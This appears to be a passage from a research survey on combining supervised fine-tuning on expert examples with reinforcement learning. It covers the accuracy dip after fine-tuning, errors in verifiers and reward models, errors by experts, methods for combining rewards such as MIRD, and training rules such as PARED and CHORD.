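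Most of the drop in general performance came from a single test of Chinese pronouns, on which SFT cut the score from 85.2 to 74.5. The mathematics score, the one closest to a reward, went up. These results show that imitating a correct expert can damage other skills, but they are weak evidence that confident conflicts lower the reward the developers are training for.

### A low probability can also mark a gap

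A token may be improbable because the model hasn't learned something yet. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, point out that probability alone cannot distinguish such a gap from a harmful conflict. When there is a gap, the large gradient is useful because it lets the model learn a fact or a step of reasoning to which it had assigned a low probability. A rule that shrinks the gradient of every improbable token would preserve the model's existing habits and hinder it from learning new things.

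Entropy helps with gaps where the model is uncertain, but a model can also be confidently wrong. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that EAFT would then preserve the mistake, and that it is a poor choice for correcting outdated facts. In another of their experiments, ignoring the expert wherever the model was confident hurt performance. When they dropped the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, regardless of the probability the model gave the expert's token, the mathematics score fell to 65.6, from 68.3 before training. This also removed tokens on which the model and the expert agreed, but those have gradients close to zero, so the lower score more likely came from losing the tokens on which they disagreed.

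Wang and colleagues also object that EAFT does not directly control the effect of a token's probability. In the table, agreement and conflict have the same entropy, so EAFT gives them the same weight and the conflict still pushes 19 times as hard. Their own method multiplies the push by a power of the token's probability, using a higher power when the model's predictions are more concentrated. This further shrinks the push from conflicts, but it too relies on the model's confidence, which doesn't show whether the model or the expert is right.

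Continuation values can help identify which differences from the expert matter. If the model reaches the right answer equally often after "ball" and after "truncated icosahedron", the conflict is only about wording. If it does so more often after the expert's token, the model would benefit from learning to use that token.

### When longer SFT leaves less for RL to gain

Long training on one style can reduce the variety of answers that RL learns from. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran RL on Mistral-Small-24B, a pretrained model, after 0, 100 or 500 steps of SFT on about 15,000 short mathematics solutions. SFT gave the model a head start in RL but lowered the accuracy it could reach, and 500 steps lowered it more than 100. Without SFT, RL raised the average on six benchmarks from 27.6 to 49.6, and the model went from checking its work and backtracking in almost none of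 its responses to doing so in about half. After 500 steps of SFT, checking became less common late in RL.

The examples may explain part of this. They were short solutions from the NuminaMath collection, in a style that leaves little room for backtracking. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on other short solutions from the same collection, which they describe as uneven, with steps missing. Eight passes over 20,000 of them lowered the model's score on MATH-500 from 77.8% to 74.8% and its coding score from 37.5% to 20.4%, with little or no recovery. Training on a stronger model's short solutions to the same problems raised the scores to 82.4% and 40.3%. Zeng and colleagues considered their selection high-quality, but their experiment cannot separate the effect of more SFT from the effect of those examples.

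*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of repeating the same examples during SFT. With Mistral-NeMo-12B, the score after SFT kept rising for up to four passes through the data, but the score after RL stopped improving after two. With Qwen3-4B, SFT raised the score before RL but lowered the score after RL. Later work found the same pattern outside general mathematics. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), which trained agents to navigate screens, RL reached its highest reward when it started from a model with one pass of SFT, even though models with up to five passes were available and the one-pass model began RL with a lower reward. *SignalReasoner* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model working on wireless-signal problems was noticeably less accurate after RL when RL started from the last SFT checkpoint rather than an earlier one.

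But long SFT does not always limit RL. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), continuing SFT until the model had almost memorised the examples neither improved nor harmed the results of later RL, but stopping too early did harm them. Luo and colleagues likewise found that SFT on a small number of long solutions could hold back later RL in models of up to 3 billion parameters, while a large number made RL faster and more successful. RL that starts in the middle of the dip starts with a model that gives long, unreliable responses.

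Limozin and colleagues' high scores from SFT followed by RL also count against a general rule. During RL, their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model shortened its responses from about 5,000 tokens to 3,700 while its reward rose, so it could drop some of the expert's wordiness without losing accuracy. The 2026 survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* concludes that long SFT helps when no RL follows, but that too much may be undesirable before RL. The right amount depends on the task. In the CHORD experiments, longer SFT prepared the model better for RL in mathematics, while one pass was slightly better for tool use.

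### Telling a passing cost from a lasting loss

A drop in accuracy soon after SFT begins doesn't show which kind it is, but response length is a first clue. Ren and colleagues found that responses tended to be longest when accuracy was lowest, and became shorter as accuracy recovered. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) treats a high share of cut-off responses as a sign that a model needs more SFT. Late in training, however, longer responses can mean that more SFT would make things worse. When Ren and colleagues trained for 16 passes with a high, constant learning rate, responses grew longer again late in training while accuracy fell, even in mathematics.

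Some models never recover from the dip. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, Qwen2.5-0.5B fell from 14% to 11%, even after training on 220,000 examples. Ren and colleagues found that training on long solutions gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model little or no gain on any test, but helped a 14-billion-parameter model on nearly all of them. A model too weak to learn the expert's method may learn only to write longer solutions.

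Sampling many answers per problem shows whether RL can still improve an SFT model. Suppose two SFT models are each correct 50% of the time. The first solves every problem in half of its attempts, while the second always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. With 64 attempts per problem, the first model will almost certainly solve every problem at least once, while the second will still solve only half. RL can bring the first model close to 100%, but it has no correct answers to reinforce on the problems the second model never solves.

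Kang and colleagues ranked SFT models before RL by the share of problems each solved at least once in 64 attempts. For Llama-3-8B, this ranking correlated at 0.95 with the ranking after RL, compared with 0.75 for ordinary accuracy. Loss on held-out expert solutions did almost as well, at 0.94. However, this loss cannot be used to compare models trained on different experts, because it also reflects differences in style.

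A fine-tuning method can raise a model's accuracy and still reduce how much the model later gains from RL. In 2025 Wu and colleagues proposed multiplying each token's SFT loss by the model's own probability for that token. *PriFT* (2026) found that models trained this way were stronger than ordinary SFT models before RL but gained less from it, especially in the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts.

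The most direct way to test whether SFT does lasting harm is to run the same RL on the model from before SFT and the model from after it, until both stop improving. In *ORION* (2025), a model learned through SFT to reason in a compact symbolic notation, and its average accuracy fell by 35.5 percentage points. RL then brought it close to the original model's accuracy, with reasoning about a tenth as long. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, the models with SFT started RL ahead of those without it but finished behind, so a comparison in the first few iterations would have favored the models that ended up worse.

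## Mistaken rewards, mistaken experts and what a conflict tells us

In the last section's examples, the expert and the verifier were both right, and accuracy fell because the model could not yet do what the expert did. Often, though, one of the signals doesn't match what people want. If an expert and a reward rank responses differently, and the difference matters to the people who will read them, at least one of the two is wrong. Developers can therefore look for errors where the two conflict.

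A conflict can also suggest which signal to doubt. Suppose a reward model picks the better of two responses 72% of the time, about as often as the reward models of Ouyang and colleagues matched people's choices, and an expert picks the better one 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 32% of pairs. The expert is right in 78% of those disagreements and the reward model in only 22%, even though the reward model is right 72% of the time overall. If the annotators whose choices trained the reward model tend to make the same mistakes as the expert, the two will disagree less often, and their agreement will be weaker evidence that they are right.

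### How a reward goes wrong

A verifier can reward a wrong response (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on these mistakes, separates random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the response, such as its format. Random errors mostly weaken training. If a verifier rewards 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but right answers still earn more. With a systematic error, the model can learn to seek or avoid the property involved. The earlier verifier that accepted only decimals, for example, would teach the model to avoid fractions.

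*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports counts of both kinds of mistake on 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based checker wrongly accepted no answers but wrongly rejected 52, including 0.028672 when the reference answer was the equivalent fraction 448/15625. A language model acting as judge wrongly rejected 81 answers and wrongly accepted 168, including one with an empty answer box. With those counts, right answers could earn at most 0.035 more than wrong ones on average, whatever share of the 500 was right, so this judge was almost useless as a source of reward.

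According to *TinyV* (2025), the main cause of false negatives in rule-based checkers is ordinary language in the response or the reference answer. Numerical tolerances cause false positives. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a checker whose tolerance grew with the correct number, so it rejected every answer that was off by one when that number was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer above that. The paper also gives a way to find false negatives without a human or a stronger model to arbitrate. A correct answer is rewritten without changing its meaning, so any rejection must be an error. The same method can settle some conflicts between an expert and a verifier, because the verifier is at fault if its verdict on the expert's answer changes with the notation.

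Reward models make errors about style as well as fact. Length, the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text can all raise a response's score without making it more helpful, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) tries to correct for these four features. But correcting a bias can create the opposite one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether five reward models scored correct answers to school mathematics problems above incorrect ones. An older model did no better than chance on answers of ordinary length, but usually chose the correct answer when it was nearly three times as long. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, did worse on the long correct answers and sometimes preferred a short wrong one.

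All five models also preferred a confident wrong answer to the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front of it. When the hedge was added to the correct answer, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%, so an expert who admits doubt would tend to score below one who hides it.

Human writers may also be at a disadvantage. Fein and colleagues found that scores depend on how closely a response resembles the style of particular language models, and *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly prefer text from the model they were built on. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), standard reward models performed close to chance on 1,800 pairs of creative texts that were all grammatical, accurate and matched for length. This suggests that reward models measure little of what makes writing good beyond such cues.

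### How an expert goes wrong

Some experts are not very good at the task. *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026) asked 21 specialists to rate plans for handling research data without telling them who wrote each one. The human-written plans were samples from the NIH, the US medical research agency, and would have been a natural choice of expert examples. Only nine of the 21 raters were satisfied with them, and the raters scored a GPT model's plans significantly higher. In *Mind Companion* (2026), eleven mental health professionals compared a therapist's replies with replies by GPT-5.2. On a scale of collaboration with the client, the model averaged 5.41 and the therapist 3.28. The test used only ten pairs of replies, and a reply that looks weak in a short extract may have made sense in the whole session.

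Other experts could do better but lack the time or space. The doctors in *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark built from Chinese online consultations, had to keep each message under a strict length limit. A model that imitated them would learn to be brief with patients whether or not that helped. The benchmark uses the doctors' replies only as a starting point for its scoring criteria, and physicians then remove any criteria that fit the original reply too closely.

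An expert's habits also go into the training data. When the expert is a language model, these can include habits that few readers would defend. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) describes clichés, ornate prose and needless explanation as common faults of AI writing.

### When a reward model outscored professional writers

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) reports an early test of experts against a learned reward. The researchers hired professional writers to compose nearly ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. They had two RL-trained models answer the same prompts, one trained to be helpful and harmless and the other only to be helpful. Each model wrote 17 responses per prompt, and the researchers kept the one that their reward model (which the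 paper calls a preference model) ranked in the middle.

The reward model typically scored the models' responses above the writers'. Crowdworkers preferred the models' responses only slightly, choosing the helpful and harmless model over the writers 56% of the time and the helpfulness-only model 51% of the time. On the usual scale, where a one-point lead means a 73% chance of being preferred, these rates correspond to leads of about 0.24 and 0.04 points, so a well-calibrated reward model would have scored writers and models almost equally.

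Bai and colleagues caution that the higher scores may largely reflect overfitting, since RL had trained the models to score well on this same reward model. Keeping the middle-scoring response of 17 avoided showing only the highest scorers, but that response still came from a model trained this way. The researchers also considered many of the writers' prompts "softball questions" that a model would easily answer well. In the examples they print, both writers and models make mistakes. One writer gave an arguably misleading statistic about oil spills from fracking, and the model corrected a paragraph's grammar but gave a partly inaccurate account of its fixes.

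In the more recent *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 105 researchers compared reviews of scientific literature on topics they knew. AI systems won only 208 of 904 decisive matches against human drafts, or 23%. The researchers ranked the human drafts first, ahead of nine AI systems, whereas a language model prompted to act as judge ranked them eighth out of ten. Overfitting is a less likely explanation here than in 2022, because the judge was a general-purpose model with a short prompt, not a reward the systems had trained against. The researchers agreed with one another on overall usefulness 86% of the time. Two judge models from different companies agreed with each other 75% of the time, but the main judge agreed with the researchers only 61% of the time. Agreement between automated judges can therefore reflect shared preferences.

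Learned rewards do not always favour AI text, however. Chakrabarty and colleagues used 1,120 pairs of one human text and one AI text, with the human text as the right choice. GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, chose the human text in 7.5% of pairs, while Skywork, a general-purpose reward model, chose it in 90.3%.

The answer also depends on whom one asks. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), writers with postgraduate training competed with language models at imitating well-known authors. Expert judges preferred the human writing in 82.7% of cases when the models worked from prompts alone, but preferred the AI writing in 62% of cases after the models were fine-tuned on the authors' complete works. Lay judges preferred the AI writing in both conditions. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), general readers favoured the prompted models'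 writing for its quality but barely agreed with one another, while trained readers agreed moderately. A reward model fitted to general readers' choices would conflict with a trained writer's judgment even if it predicted those choices perfectly. Developers would have to decide whose preferences the model should serve.

### Why multiplying the evidence fails

If developers cannot tell which source is wrong, they might try to combine the two. The standard way to combine independent evidence is to multiply likelihoods, where a likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, explain why this fails under misspecification, when a method makes a false assumption about how the evidence reflects what people want. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but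 usually eats cake. She may mention toast to impress her friends, or she may choose cake in moments of weakness. A method that takes her words literally and one that takes her choices literally will assign high probability to different preferences, and at least one will be wrong.

Suppose Alice might really want cake, toast or pasta, each equally likely at first.

| | Cake | Toast | Pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
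| Likelihood from what she says | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood from what she eats | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.01 |
| Probability after rescaling | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

The result is 85% confidence in pasta, which neither source supported. Each source almost rules out the other's most probable option, which leaves pasta, an unlikely but possible option under both. This conclusion would be right if both methods were sound, in which case such a clash would be rare, but it is an artefact when one of them is misspecified.

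Bell curves fail in a different way, because a conflict between the sources should make the agent less certain but has no effect on its certainty. If each source estimates a reward with a standard deviation of 1, the combined estimate lies halfway between them with a standard deviation of 0.71, whether the two estimates coincide or lie a hundred points apart.

### Four things to ask of a combined reward

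Krasheninnikov and colleagues instead look for a broad distribution over possible rewards. They have in mind an agent that can act now, learn more about the reward later, and avoid actions that would close off options in the meantime. Each reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the price and the duration of a flight. They propose four desiderata:

1. The distribution should include every reward that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other, since each source may be wrong about different features.
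2. It should include every trade-off between features that lies between those of the two sources.
3. If both sources lead to the same behaviour, the rewards in the distribution should mostly lead to it too. The strong version applies this to each feature separately, and the medium version only when the two behaviours match on every feature. The weak version applies only if all the mixed rewards from the first desideratum also lead to the same behaviour.
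4. The behaviours favoured by the two sources should come up about equally often.

Their example for the second desideratum is an assistant that books a flight for Alice. She says she wants the shortest flight, which gives a reward of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. In the past she has usually taken cheap flights, which gives a reward of −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. Under the first reward, an hour of her time is worth $9, and under the second it is worth 11 cents. Four flights are available, and the best one depends on what an hour is worth to her.

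| Value of an hour | Best flight |
|---|---|
| Under $0.25 | $1, 9 hours |
| $0.25 to $1.33 | $2, 5 hours |
| $1.33 to $3 | $6, 2 hours |
| Over $3 | $9, 1 hour |

If the assistant added the two rewards, it would value an hour at $1 and book the $2 flight without asking. The first desideratum alone isn't enough either, because mixing the weights produces two new rewards, (−1, −1) and (−9, −9), but an hour is still worth $1 under both. No reward in the set therefore favours the $6 flight. The second desideratum keeps all four flights possible, so the assistant has a reason to ask Alice before it books.

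The first and third desiderata are in tension, because allowing for more kinds of error in the sources means assuming less about what they jointly support.

### MIRD and MIRD-IF

Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) combines the sources through the behaviour they produce. To draw one reward from the distribution, it

1. draws a number b between 0 and 1 at random
2. simulates a set of behaviours, each of which comes from an agent pursuing the first reward with probability b and from one pursuing the second otherwise
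3. finds a single reward that would explain the whole set, using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour.

Repeating these steps gives the full distribution. In the experiments, b came from a distribution weighted towards extreme values, and about 41% of draws were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that an agent following any reward drawn this way has average features on the straight line between those of the two original agents. The proof assumes agents that usually, but not always, choose the best action. If both original agents use soap when they wash up, so does every agent in between, which satisfies the strong version of the third desideratum. The true reward is a weighted sum of the features, so along this line it is lowest at one of the ends. Following a reward from MIRD is therefore never worse, on average, than following the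 worse of the two sources.

In the flight example, MIRD may lead an agent to pass over the flight Alice wants. Its simulated bookings contain almost only the $1 and $9 flights, and an even mix of these averages $5 and 5 hours. Dollars and hours add up to 7 and 8 for the two middle flights, compared with 10 for each of the extremes. A reward can reproduce the average of the mix only by treating both expense and delay as good, and an agent with that reward would not book either of the middle flights.

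The variant MIRD-IF (for "independent features") simulates agents for all the mixed rewards in the first desideratum, not just for the two original rewards. The number of mixed rewards doubles with each feature on which the sources differ, so ten such features would give 1,024. The paper compares MIRD and MIRD-IF with five simpler methods.

| Method | Mixed rewards | Trade-offs | Shared behaviour | Balance |
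|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two rewards | no | no | medium | no |
| Multiply bell curves | yes | yes | none | no |
| Average the two with random weights | no | no | medium | roughly |
| Average all mixed rewards with random weights | yes | yes | weak | roughly |
| Pick a mixed reward at random | yes | no | weak | yes |
| MIRD | no | no | strong | yes |
| MIRD-IF | yes | yes | weak | yes |

The experiments take place in a small simulated kitchen. The agent can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or avocado toast, and it cannot undo any of these steps. It chooses the action a with the highest value of

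Q(a) − λ × average over r of max(Q_r(nothing) − Q_r(a), 0),

where Q(a) is the total reward it expects after the action and Q_r(a) is the same total under one reward r from the distribution. The second term penalises an action for reducing what the agent could still achieve under the other rewards.

In the first test, one source gave 3 points for cake, the other gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. MIRD made dough, because neither original agent would ever make pasta. MIRD-IF left the flour alone, because one of its mixed rewards gives points only for pasta. Making dough is sensible if one source is right about everything, but if both overrate their favourite dish, the agent should wait, as MIRD-IF did.

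When both sources favoured cake, the agent made it under every method except the one that multiplies bell curves. That method estimated cake's value at 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.71, which leaves a 22% chance that the value is negative, so the agent did nothing. In a third test, one source rewarded toast with 1 point and the other rewarded cake with between 0.01 and 0.7. The two MIRD methods were the least likely to favour toast because of its larger reward, although the agent sometimes did nothing under them because the inferred reward for dough was negative. These are toy results, each checked over five random seeds, and the paper does not test whether an agent would learn the true reward by asking questions.

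### What a language model would need

MIRD needs several changes before it can work on language models. The kitchen is small enough that the best behaviour can be computed exactly, but nobody can list every response to a prompt. The features would have to come from a neural network, and the reward might not be a simple weighted sum of them. Every draw also needs its own run of inverse RL, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues say could take too much computation to be practical. A robot may not know what its actions will do, but this difficulty disappears for language models because adding a token to a text has only one possible result.

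They also note that a policy could replace one of the input rewards, which suits an expert who supplies text but no scores. In the three-answer example, the expert writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and RL at β = 1 leads to 0.33, 0.54 and 0.13. An even mix of the two is 0.51, 0.37 and 0.12. Measured against the original model, the implicit reward of that mix is 0.03 for A, 0.21 for B and −0.54 for C. The expert and the RL policy both indicate that the original model writes C too often. The mix keeps that correction and gives A and B rewards closer to zero. Other values of b can reverse the order of A and B, but C stays last. In practice, this would mean fine-tuning a separate copy of the model on each mixture.

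Developers would then need a rule for using many rewards, since ordinary RL uses one number per response. For example, they could train only on comparisons where the sampled rewards agree and send the rest to human annotators.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimate a distribution over rewards for language models with less computation. Their reward is a weighted sum of a model's internal features, and they fit it to pairs of responses, one from before and one from after RL made the model less toxic. They split the pairs into five rounds and update the distribution after each. A new RL run with the first round's reward produced incoherent, evasive text, but rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as well as the original reward.

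Bou and colleagues' updates multiply likelihoods. With their model, a fully optimised update can only narrow the distribution of each weight, even if the new pairs contradict the old ones. The steady narrowing they report is therefore not evidence that the sources agree. They treat a widening distribution as a warning of conflict or misspecification, but the method would need a different warning sign to detect a conflict between an expert and a reward.

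*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) offers another protection against misspecification. With enough data, its method for learning from preferences gives the right result if either the model of people's preferences or the reference policy is correct, without anyone having to know which. It offers no such guarantee if both are wrong.

### Learning the reward from the expert

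Developers can derive the reward from the expert's examples rather than reconcile two separate signals. The reward is then less likely to conflict with the examples. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a reward model this way without preference data. PARED, the method Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) present in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, also derives its reward from examples and keeps it simple enough to inspect.

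PARED describes each response by eight numbers: a language model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, five topic proportions, and length. A small classifier uses these numbers, their squares and their products to learn to distinguish the expert's responses from those of the model being fine-tuned. The reward for a response is log D, where D is the classifier's probability that the expert wrote it. RL increases this reward under a KL penalty, and the classifier is refitted to the model's latest responses during training.

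The main experiment used 4,000 responses by GPT-5.1, half for adults and half for children, to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Another language model compared the trained models' responses with the original model's. The table gives the share of comparisons each trained model won, leaving out ties.

| Training | 4,000 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% | 64.6% |
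| SFT, then RL on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% | – |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | – |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |

With 4,000 examples, training directly to raise the helpfulness and harmlessness scores undid some of SFT's gains, while PARED added to them. Unlike this direct approach, PARED rewards the scores only to the extent that they distinguish the expert from the model. PARED did not have this advantage on Gemma 3-4B, where SFT followed by PARED won 61.8% of comparisons, compared with 75.9% for SFT followed by RL on the raw scores.

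A reward learned from expert examples can end up scoring the expert below the model. When Wiliński and colleagues fitted the classifier once and then froze it, it favored longer responses. RL after SFT raised the average response from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the expert averaged 532. By the end, the reward scored an expert response above a model response in only 7.6% of random pairs, and the model's win rate was 58.1%. Bai and colleagues had seen the same reversal, with a reward model ranking trained models above human writers, but in Wiliński and colleagues' experiment the cause is visible in the classifier's coefficients. Refitting the classifier kept responses near 648 tokens and brought the share of pairs in which the expert scored higher back to about 54%. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, with a win rate of 83.7% even when the classifier was frozen.

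Despite the paper's title, the examples came from language models, not people, and a single language model judged the main comparisons. The results therefore show that PARED can bring a small model closer to a larger one, but not how well it would learn from human experts.

Experts can also help train a reward model by editing text. Chakrabarty and colleagues used 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had improved, each with a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. They trained a small network on 1,000 of these to predict the scores and pick the better version. Most of the content stays the same when an expert edits a paragraph, so comparing the two versions shows what the expert would change. With only a finished example, those improvements can't be separated from the choice of what to write about.

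On a benchmark of 4,729 judgements of writing quality, the edit-based reward chose the preferred text 74.3% of the time, averaged over five datasets. Skywork averaged 60.5% and GPT-4o 40.9%. One of the five datasets inflates the result, because an AI detector also scores 100% on it. Without that dataset, the edit-based reward's average falls to 67.9%. On the crowdworkers' judgements it scores 51.0%, no better than chance.

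A test with nine professional writers is more convincing. For each of 100 AI drafts, the researchers generated 20 edited versions and used the reward to pick the best. The writers ranked that version, a random edited version and the draft, and the average ranks were 1.58, 2.09 and 2.26. Their preferences matched the reward scores on 66% of pairs, and on 72.2% of pairs whose scores differed by more than a point.

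### The expert's errors come too

The objection to both methods is that a reward learned from an expert also reflects the expert's mistakes. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) shows how wrong the learned reward can be when the expert had fewer options than the method assumes. In its example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

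In one simulation, a person considers only routes that end at a goal, and so demonstrates a long route through lava. The robot assumes that the person also considered and rejected a route that avoids the lava, and it learns a badly wrong reward. In the worst cases, the robot takes the demonstration to mean the opposite of what it did. Some mismatches between the person's actual options and those the robot assumes do no harm on average, but the worst ones occur when the robot wrongly assumes that the best option was available to the person.

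Like the shopper, the doctors in *MedRealMM* were constrained, in their case by a limit on the length of their replies. A classifier like PARED's, trained to tell their replies from a model's longer ones, would learn that short replies are better, even though the doctors had to keep theirs short. RL would then shorten the model's replies even in consultations that have no length limit. Building the limit into the method, or removing length from its features, would help, but developers would first have to know about the limit.

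The edit-based reward was trained only on AI text and edited AI text, so it had not fully learned to reward better human writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, which they scored 10 each, and 80 published paragraphs by trained writers, which they scored 7.5 each. The retrained reward gave writing by 50 award-winning authors, including those five, a median score of 8.9. It gave text by language models working from the same short prompts between 4.8 and 6.6. That suggests the reward generalised to other authors, but the researchers had partly assumed the ranking of prize-winners above everyone else when they chose the training scores.

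Zhao and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own work. Giving their automated judge examples of expert decisions raised the correlation between its ranking of systems and the experts' ranking from 0.47 to 0.79. They warn that a judge matched to experts this way could favour familiar styles and fashionable topics over unconventional work that is just as valuable.

A reward that copies the expert also can't be used to find the expert's errors. A perfect copy of the expert who is right 90% of the time would never conflict with that expert, so the 10% of choices that are wrong would go unnoticed. The independent reward model, which is right only 72% of the time, would conflict with 72% of those wrong choices. It would also conflict with 28% of the expert's right choices, so someone would still have to check which conflicts were the expert's errors.

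## Training rules that let the reward decide when to imitate

Developers who keep expert examples and the reward as separate signals need a rule for combining them when they conflict. The simplest rule gives each a fixed weight. Newer rules reduce the weight of the expert examples over time, or on particular updates, responses or tokens, and most use the reward to decide where to reduce it.

### A fixed weight on the examples

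In *Beyond Two-Stage Training*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trained three models on an equally weighted sum of the SFT and RL objectives. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the example solutions, and a verifier supplied the reward. All three models did worse than with RL alone. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. BRIDGE is the method they propose instead of the sum.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B |
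|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 20.7 | 26.6 |
| SFT | 27.9 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| RL | 32.2 | 21.8 | 42.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 32.2 | 18.9 | 45.5 |
| SFT and RL, fixed sum | 29.4 | 20.0 | 40.1 |
| CHORD | 32.5 | 20.8 | 45.9 |
| BRIDGE | 36.0 | 24.7 | 49.9 |

The result is unlikely to be chance. On MATH-500, the largest test in which each problem has a single short answer, Qwen2.5-3B solved 44 fewer problems with the sum than with RL alone. Response length may explain part of the drop, though. RL training cut off this model's responses at about 4,000 tokens, and DeepSeek-R1's solutions averaged over 6,000 in the CHORD experiments (on different problems), so a model that copied the expert well could have been cut off before it finished.

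A fixed weight also limits how far the reward can rise, because the pull towards the expert never weakens. In the three-answer example, the probability of the accepted answer, B, settles at 45% under an equally weighted sum, while RL without a penalty would bring it close to 100%.

### CHORD's schedule and token weight

CHORD changes the balance during training. Zhang and colleagues use the loss

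(1 − μ) × GRPO loss + μ × SFT loss,

and in mathematics they lower μ from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps, then hold it there. The SFT loss starts with nine times the weight of the RL loss and ends with one nineteenth. SFT followed by RL is the special case in which μ drops from 1 to 0 in a single step. If we treat the GRPO loss as minus the mean reward, the best policy in the three-answer example writes B 22% of the time at μ = 0.9 and 96% of the time at μ = 0.05.

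The schedule earned more reward than fixed weights of 0.5, 0.1 or 0.02, and even the smallest was not clearly better than RL alone. The schedule's final weight lies between 0.02 and 0.1, so its advantage probably comes from imitating heavily at the start rather than from that final weight.

A second version, CHORD-φ, keeps μ at 0.1 and multiplies the loss on each expert token by p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for that token. This changes the size of the SFT gradient on the token's logit from 1 − p to p(1 − p)².

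| Model's probability for the expert's token | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push under SFT | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Weight p(1 − p) | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| Push under CHORD-φ | 0.0098 | 0.125 | 0.0001 |

CHORD-φ pushes about 13 times harder on the token with probability 0.5 than on the token with probability 0.01, which ordinary SFT pushes hardest. Its weight is highest at a probability of 0.5, but its push is largest at one third.

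The factor p reduces the influence of expert tokens that are unlikely under the model. The factor 1 − p keeps training from repeatedly reinforcing tokens that are already likely. When Zhang and colleagues weighted tokens by p alone, as Wu and colleagues had proposed, this reinforcement made the model's entropy collapse, which left RL with little variety to learn from.

The table gives the main results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics and general knowledge, and for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on tool use.

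| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 46.2 |
| Best SFT | 55.9 | 15.8 | 15.2 | 38.4 | 69.8 |
| Best SFT, then RL | 58.4 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 51.3 | 76.1 |
| RL alone | 52.1 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 45.8 | 77.1 |
| CHORD, decaying μ | 60.8 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 43.3 | 77.6 |
| CHORD-φ | 62.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 56.2 | 78.5 |

CHORD-φ and the version with the decaying schedule score similarly in mathematics, but CHORD-φ scores 13 points higher on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. It also copied less of the expert's style. Its mathematics responses averaged 2,444 tokens, while those from the decaying schedule averaged 6,081, which is close to the length of the expert's responses.

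In Chen and colleagues' tests, CHORD beat RL alone by 3.0 points on Qwen3-8B and 0.3 on Qwen2.5-3B, but trailed it by 1.0 on Llama. The exact form of the token weight may not matter much. In a shorter experiment, training only on the 5% of expert tokens with the highest entropy scored 17.2 on AIME 2024, compared with 14.0 for weighting tokens by p(1 − p), though it did slightly worse on the other two mathematics tests. Giving extra weight to improbable tokens did far worse, scoring 3.8.

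CHORD's schedule for μ depends on the training step and its token weight depends on the model's confidence, so neither uses the reward. CHORD-φ would give almost no weight to a fact to which the model assigns a probability of 1%. Zhang and colleagues also tried setting μ to a threshold minus the mean reward, with a minimum of zero. On tool use, a threshold of 0.5 scored 78.1, but a threshold of 0.7 scored 75.6, below RL alone. With the higher threshold, imitation continued after the reward was already fairly high.

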